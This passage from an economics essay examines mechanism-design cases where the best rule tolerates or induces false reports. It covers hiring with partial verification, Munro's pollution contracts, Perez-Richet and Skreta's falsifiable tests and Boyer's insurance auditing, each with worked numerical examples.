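Suppose the employer hires only people who claim to be outstanding. Qualified applicants lie and outstanding ones tell the truth, so both get the job, while unqualified applicants can't make the claim. The employer earns (100 + 100) ÷ 3 = 66.7 per applicant, as much as it could earn if it knew everything about them.

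No truthful rule comes close. Let u, q and o be the chances of a job for applicants who say that they are unqualified, qualified and outstanding. The unqualified will tell the truth only if u is at least q, since otherwise they would claim to be qualified. In the same way, the qualified will tell the truth only if q is at least o. The employer earns

(100 ÷ 3) × (q + o − u)

per applicant. Because u is at least q, this can't be more than (100 ÷ 3) × o, or 33.3. The employer gets that much by hiring everyone, so the best truthful rule earns half as much as the rule that rewards lying.

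The proof of the revelation principle fails when the employer tries to change its rules so that applicants get the same results without lying. Qualified applicants were getting jobs by saying "outstanding", so the new rule gives them jobs for saying "qualified". But unqualified applicants can also say "qualified", which they had no reason to do when the old rule didn't give anyone a job for saying it.

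Green and Laffont identified a condition that rules this out: if one type can pass as a second, and the second as a third, the first can also pass as the third. If the unqualified could claim to be outstanding, the employer would hire everyone under its rule and earn 33.3, the same as under the best truthful rule.

Without that condition, a payer may have trouble finding its best rule. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* proves that the problem is NP-hard, even when the only decision is yes or no and everybody wants a yes. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. An employer with limited time might sensibly consider only truthful rules, but an ideal agent wouldn't have that reason to ignore the others.

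### Polluters who overstate their costs

A regulator that pays firms to cut pollution has a similar problem, because a firm that overstates its costs may get a larger payment. Munro (2016), in *Little Green Lies*, points out that firms can't claim any cost they like. A firm with visibly new equipment from a well-known supplier can't easily pass for an ageing competitor. A firm that exaggerates must also hide the extra profit, which can be expensive. Munro simplifies these limits by letting each firm claim either its true cost or the next level up.

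With three cost levels, the regulator has to pay a low-cost firm more than its cleaning costs to keep it honest, because the firm could otherwise claim a medium cost and take the contract meant for medium-cost firms. The regulator can avoid this by making the medium-cost contract so poor that no firm wants it. Medium-cost firms then claim high costs and take the high-cost contract. Low-cost firms can't claim high costs, so the regulator no longer has to pay them extra.

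In one of Munro's examples, 38 per cent of firms have low costs, 30 per cent medium and 32 per cent high. His formulas give these contracts:

| Firm's true cost | Pollution cut, truthful scheme | Profit, truthful scheme | Pollution cut, scheme with lies | Profit, scheme with lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.4 | 0 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Medium | 5.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Low | 12.3 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 0 |

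The medium-cost firms lie and make more profit than they would under the truthful scheme. But the regulator saves so much on the low-cost firms that total profits fall from 209 to 76 per hundred firms. This saving matters because Munro assumes that raising each pound of public money costs society an extra 50 pence. The medium-cost firms also cut less pollution, so the scheme works best when there are few of them.

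Munro reports that the truthful scheme falls 24.2 per cent short of what a fully informed regulator could achieve, and the scheme with lies only 4.5 per cent. The 24.2 per cent figure looks too high. His own formulas and parameters give 4.5 per cent for the scheme with lies, but only 8.8 per cent for the truthful one. Tolerating the lies still halves the shortfall, but the gain is about 4 percentage points rather than 20. In other examples, Munro finds gains of 19 and 65 per cent of the fully informed regulator's result, which may also be too high.

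### Tests that allow for cheating

Sometimes people can tell any lie, but bigger lies cost more. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies two people who share a risk. Both can see one person's uncertain income, but he can pay to falsify what they see. For example, a farmer might pay to hide part of his harvest from his insurer. Lacker and Weinberg find that the best contract may require him to falsify his income, though never when it is at its highest. They also give conditions under which the best contract involves no falsification.

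In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how a regulator should test products when manufacturers can fake the results. One of their motives was the discovery that carmakers had installed "defeat devices", software that made vehicles run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road.

A small example from an earlier version of the paper, by Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021), shows why a regulator might want some faking. Suppose half of all car models have a quality of −3, a quarter have 1 and a quarter have 3. Quality is what the regulator gains by approving the model, so the regulator wants to approve only the 1s and 3s. Approval is worth 1 to the maker, and faking costs the maker 0.2 for every point added to the test reading.

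If the regulator approves only cars that read 3, the maker of a car with a true reading of 1 pays 0.4 to fake a 3 and gains 0.6. The maker of a car with a true reading of −3 would have to pay 1.2, more than approval is worth, so it doesn't fake the reading. The regulator approves exactly the right cars and earns an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1 per model.

Building the lie into the test would mean approving readings of 1 as well. The maker of a −3 could then fake a 1 for 0.8, and every car would pass. The regulator can keep everyone honest by approving readings of 1 only 80 per cent of the time, which makes faking one unprofitable. It then earns 0.95, the most it can earn from an honest test. The test that invites faking is therefore 5 per cent better for the regulator. It is worse for the makers, who average 0.40 after paying for the faking, compared with 0.45 from the honest test.

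Perez-Richet and Skreta extend this to products of every quality. The best test sets a pass mark above the standard the regulator cares about, and makers whose products meet that standard but fall short of the pass mark fake the higher quality needed to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test has to induce it.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from −3 to 2 and the regulator wants to approve everything above 0. If adding d points to a reading costs 2d ÷ (1 + d), the regulator should set the pass mark at 1. Faking a reading of 1 costs 1 for a product at 0 and more for anything worse, so no maker gains by faking a pass for a bad product. Half of the good products reach the pass mark by faking, and the regulator again approves all the good products and no bad ones.

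The test becomes less accurate as the cost of faking falls. If the cost falls to 1.3d ÷ (1 + d), even a pass mark of 2 is too low, because the maker of a product just below 0 could fake a reading of 2 for 0.87. The regulator then has to approve such products 13 per cent of the time when their makers submit honest readings, so that they gain nothing extra by faking. If the cost falls to d ÷ (1 + d), the regulator also has to reject a fifth of the good products, and if faking is free, it learns nothing from the test.

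Makers always pay for the faking. In the first of these cases, with the pass mark at 1, it costs them about 31 per cent of what approval is worth to them. With a slightly lower cost of faking, they can spend more than half of that value on it, although the regulator still approves exactly the right products.

A regulator might not need faking if it could detect it. Perez-Richet and Skreta note that a regulator also approves exactly the right products if it sees all falsification and can commit to rejecting anyone who tries it. Makers would then have no reason to fake anything. In the other cases, the regulator tolerates faking because it can't see who is doing it.

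### An insurer that can't commit to checking

An insurer can audit claims, but it may not be able to commit to doing so. Boyer (2001), in *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, studies policyholders who have had a real accident and may exaggerate their losses. If everyone told the truth, the insurer would gain nothing by auditing, so it would stop, and people would start to exaggerate. But if everyone with a small loss exaggerated, the insurer would audit more, and they would stop exaggerating. In Boyer's equilibrium, some people lie and the insurer audits some claims.

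Take a policy that pays 2,000 for a small loss and 5,000 for a large one, and suppose the two are equally common. An audit costs 500 and always reveals the truth. A policyholder who gets caught still receives the 2,000 but pays a penalty of 1,000, which doesn't go to the insurer. The insurer will be willing to audit some large claims and not others only if the expected saving from an audit is exactly 500. Since each lie it catches saves 3,000, one large claim in six must be false. Boyer's formula for the share of people with small losses who exaggerate gives

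500 ÷ (3,000 − 500) = 0.2,

which produces exactly that proportion.

The insurer, for its part, has to audit just enough to make lying no better than honesty. If policyholders care only about money, it audits a large claim with probability

3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 1,000) = 0.75.

For every 100 accidents, there are then 10 false claims, and the insurer unknowingly pays an average of 2.5 of them in full. These cost it 7,500, and its 45 audits cost another 22,500. In Boyer's model, insurers make no profit, so policyholders cover both costs through their premiums.

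An insurer that could commit to auditing slightly more than three-quarters of large claims would receive no false ones. It would then spend about 18,750 on audits instead of losing 30,000 to audits and fraud. But it would know that the people it audited were honest, so when an audit came due, insurer and policyholder would both gain by skipping it and sharing the money saved. Boyer accepts that everyone would be at least as well off if insurers could commit. A reputation for auditing or an outside fraud bureau may help them commit, although someone would then have to check the bureau.

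As with the judge who could check suspects' statements, a harsher penalty doesn't reduce lying. But people lie less when the reward for lying is larger, because the insurer then has more to lose by not checking. If the policy paid 4,000 more for a large loss than for a small one, instead of 3,000, only 14 per cent of people with small losses would exaggerate. This is partly why Boyer's best contract pays more than the full amount for large losses. He concedes that real insurers don't seem to do this, and suggests that the cost of selling insurance explains why.

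The insurer could remove every reason to exaggerate by paying 3,500 for any accident. But someone with a loss of 5,000 would then be 1,500 short. Policyholders who dislike that risk enough will prefer the contract that some of them abuse, even though it costs an extra 300 per accident.

### Would the payer have acted differently?

A payer can reward a false report without being wrong about anything that matters to it. One can test for such a mistake by asking whether the payer would have acted differently had it known the truth.

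The employer would not. When an applicant says "outstanding", the employer knows she is equally likely to be qualified or outstanding, and it would hire her either way. Likewise, the regulator that sets the pass mark at 1 knows that a reading of exactly 1 could come from any product between 0 and 1, and it wants to approve all such products.

Munro gives a more extreme case, with many cost levels instead of three. The regulator gives a firm that reports one cost level the contract that suits the next level down. Nearly every firm then overstates its cost by one level and gets the right contract for its true cost. A firm that told the truth would get a contract meant for a firm with lower costs and lose money on it. As the number of levels grows, the result approaches what a fully informed regulator could achieve. The regulator can work out almost every firm's true cost from its false report,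 just as the machine buyer could reverse a constant liar's answers.

A defender of the claim can say that these reports aren't lies, because everybody knows what they mean, as with the agreed meaning of "yes" in a two-coin survey. Strausz makes the argument precise by separating what people say from the evidence they show. In his example, a person with $10 in his pocket can claim to have $20 but can't produce it. In the hiring example, an applicant could truthfully say "I'm qualified", and the employer could then require her to take the test for outstanding applicants, which she can pass. The employer would still earn 66.7, and nobody would say anything false.

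Ball and Kattwinkel (2019) reach a similar conclusion from a related example in *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design*. They argue that "passing as" a type means passing a test, and that the payer should choose the test after hearing the person's claim. When claims and tests are separated in this way, truthful rules can again achieve everything that other rules can.

This works well for the employer, whose applicants had to lie only because they could not pass the harder test without claiming to be outstanding, but less well for the regulator. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) argues that a broader revelation principle, published by the economist Roger Myerson in 1982, applies even when misreporting is costly. In Myerson's version, people first tell the rule-maker the truth in private, and the rule-maker then tells them what to do. A carmaker would therefore admit that its car scores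 0.5, and the regulator would tell it to fake a 1. The carmaker is honest in private, but the reading is still false, and the regulator has now commissioned that lie. Perez-Richet and Skreta count the reading itself as the report, so in their model the truth-telling part of the principle fails.

In other cases, the payer would have acted differently had it known the truth. Boyer's insurer would refuse the 2.5 false claims if it knew which they were. In Munro's example with three cost levels, the regulator pays medium-cost firms 8.5 for cleaning that costs them 5.9, and would pay them less if it could tell them apart from high-cost firms. Both payers know how many reports are false, so they are right on average, but they lose money on individual liars.

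Employers can lose money in the same way when workers differ in how much they dislike lying. *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model with Lying Costs* (Hafalir and Menzies, 2022) studies an employer that can't see how hard a worker tries, but can ask. If the employer doesn't know how much each worker dislikes lying, some workers tell the truth and others lie.

In a simplified version, a project brings in 5 if it succeeds, which happens 80 per cent of the time if the worker tries hard and 20 per cent of the time if he doesn't. A worker values a wage at its square root, and trying hard costs him 1. Nine workers in ten would never lie about their effort, and the tenth lies freely. If the employer pays 1 to everyone who claims to have tried hard, it makes an average profit of

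0.9 × (4 − 1) + 0.1 × (1 − 1) = 2.7.

To get the tenth worker to try hard too, the employer has to pay only for success, at 2.78 each time. Nobody then has a reason to lie, but profit falls to 4 − 0.8 × 2.78 = 1.78. The employer earns more by believing everyone unless more than about 40 per cent of its workers are liars.

The lazy worker gains by deceiving this employer at its expense, and the employer would not pay him if it knew. Yet an ideal agent would choose this arrangement, which contradicts the strict reading as well as the loose one. The reason is the same as for the trust threshold, where the agent accepted some dishonest sellers because it couldn't otherwise trade with the honest ones. Boyer's insurer also accepts deception at its own expense, but it would stop if it could commit to its audits.
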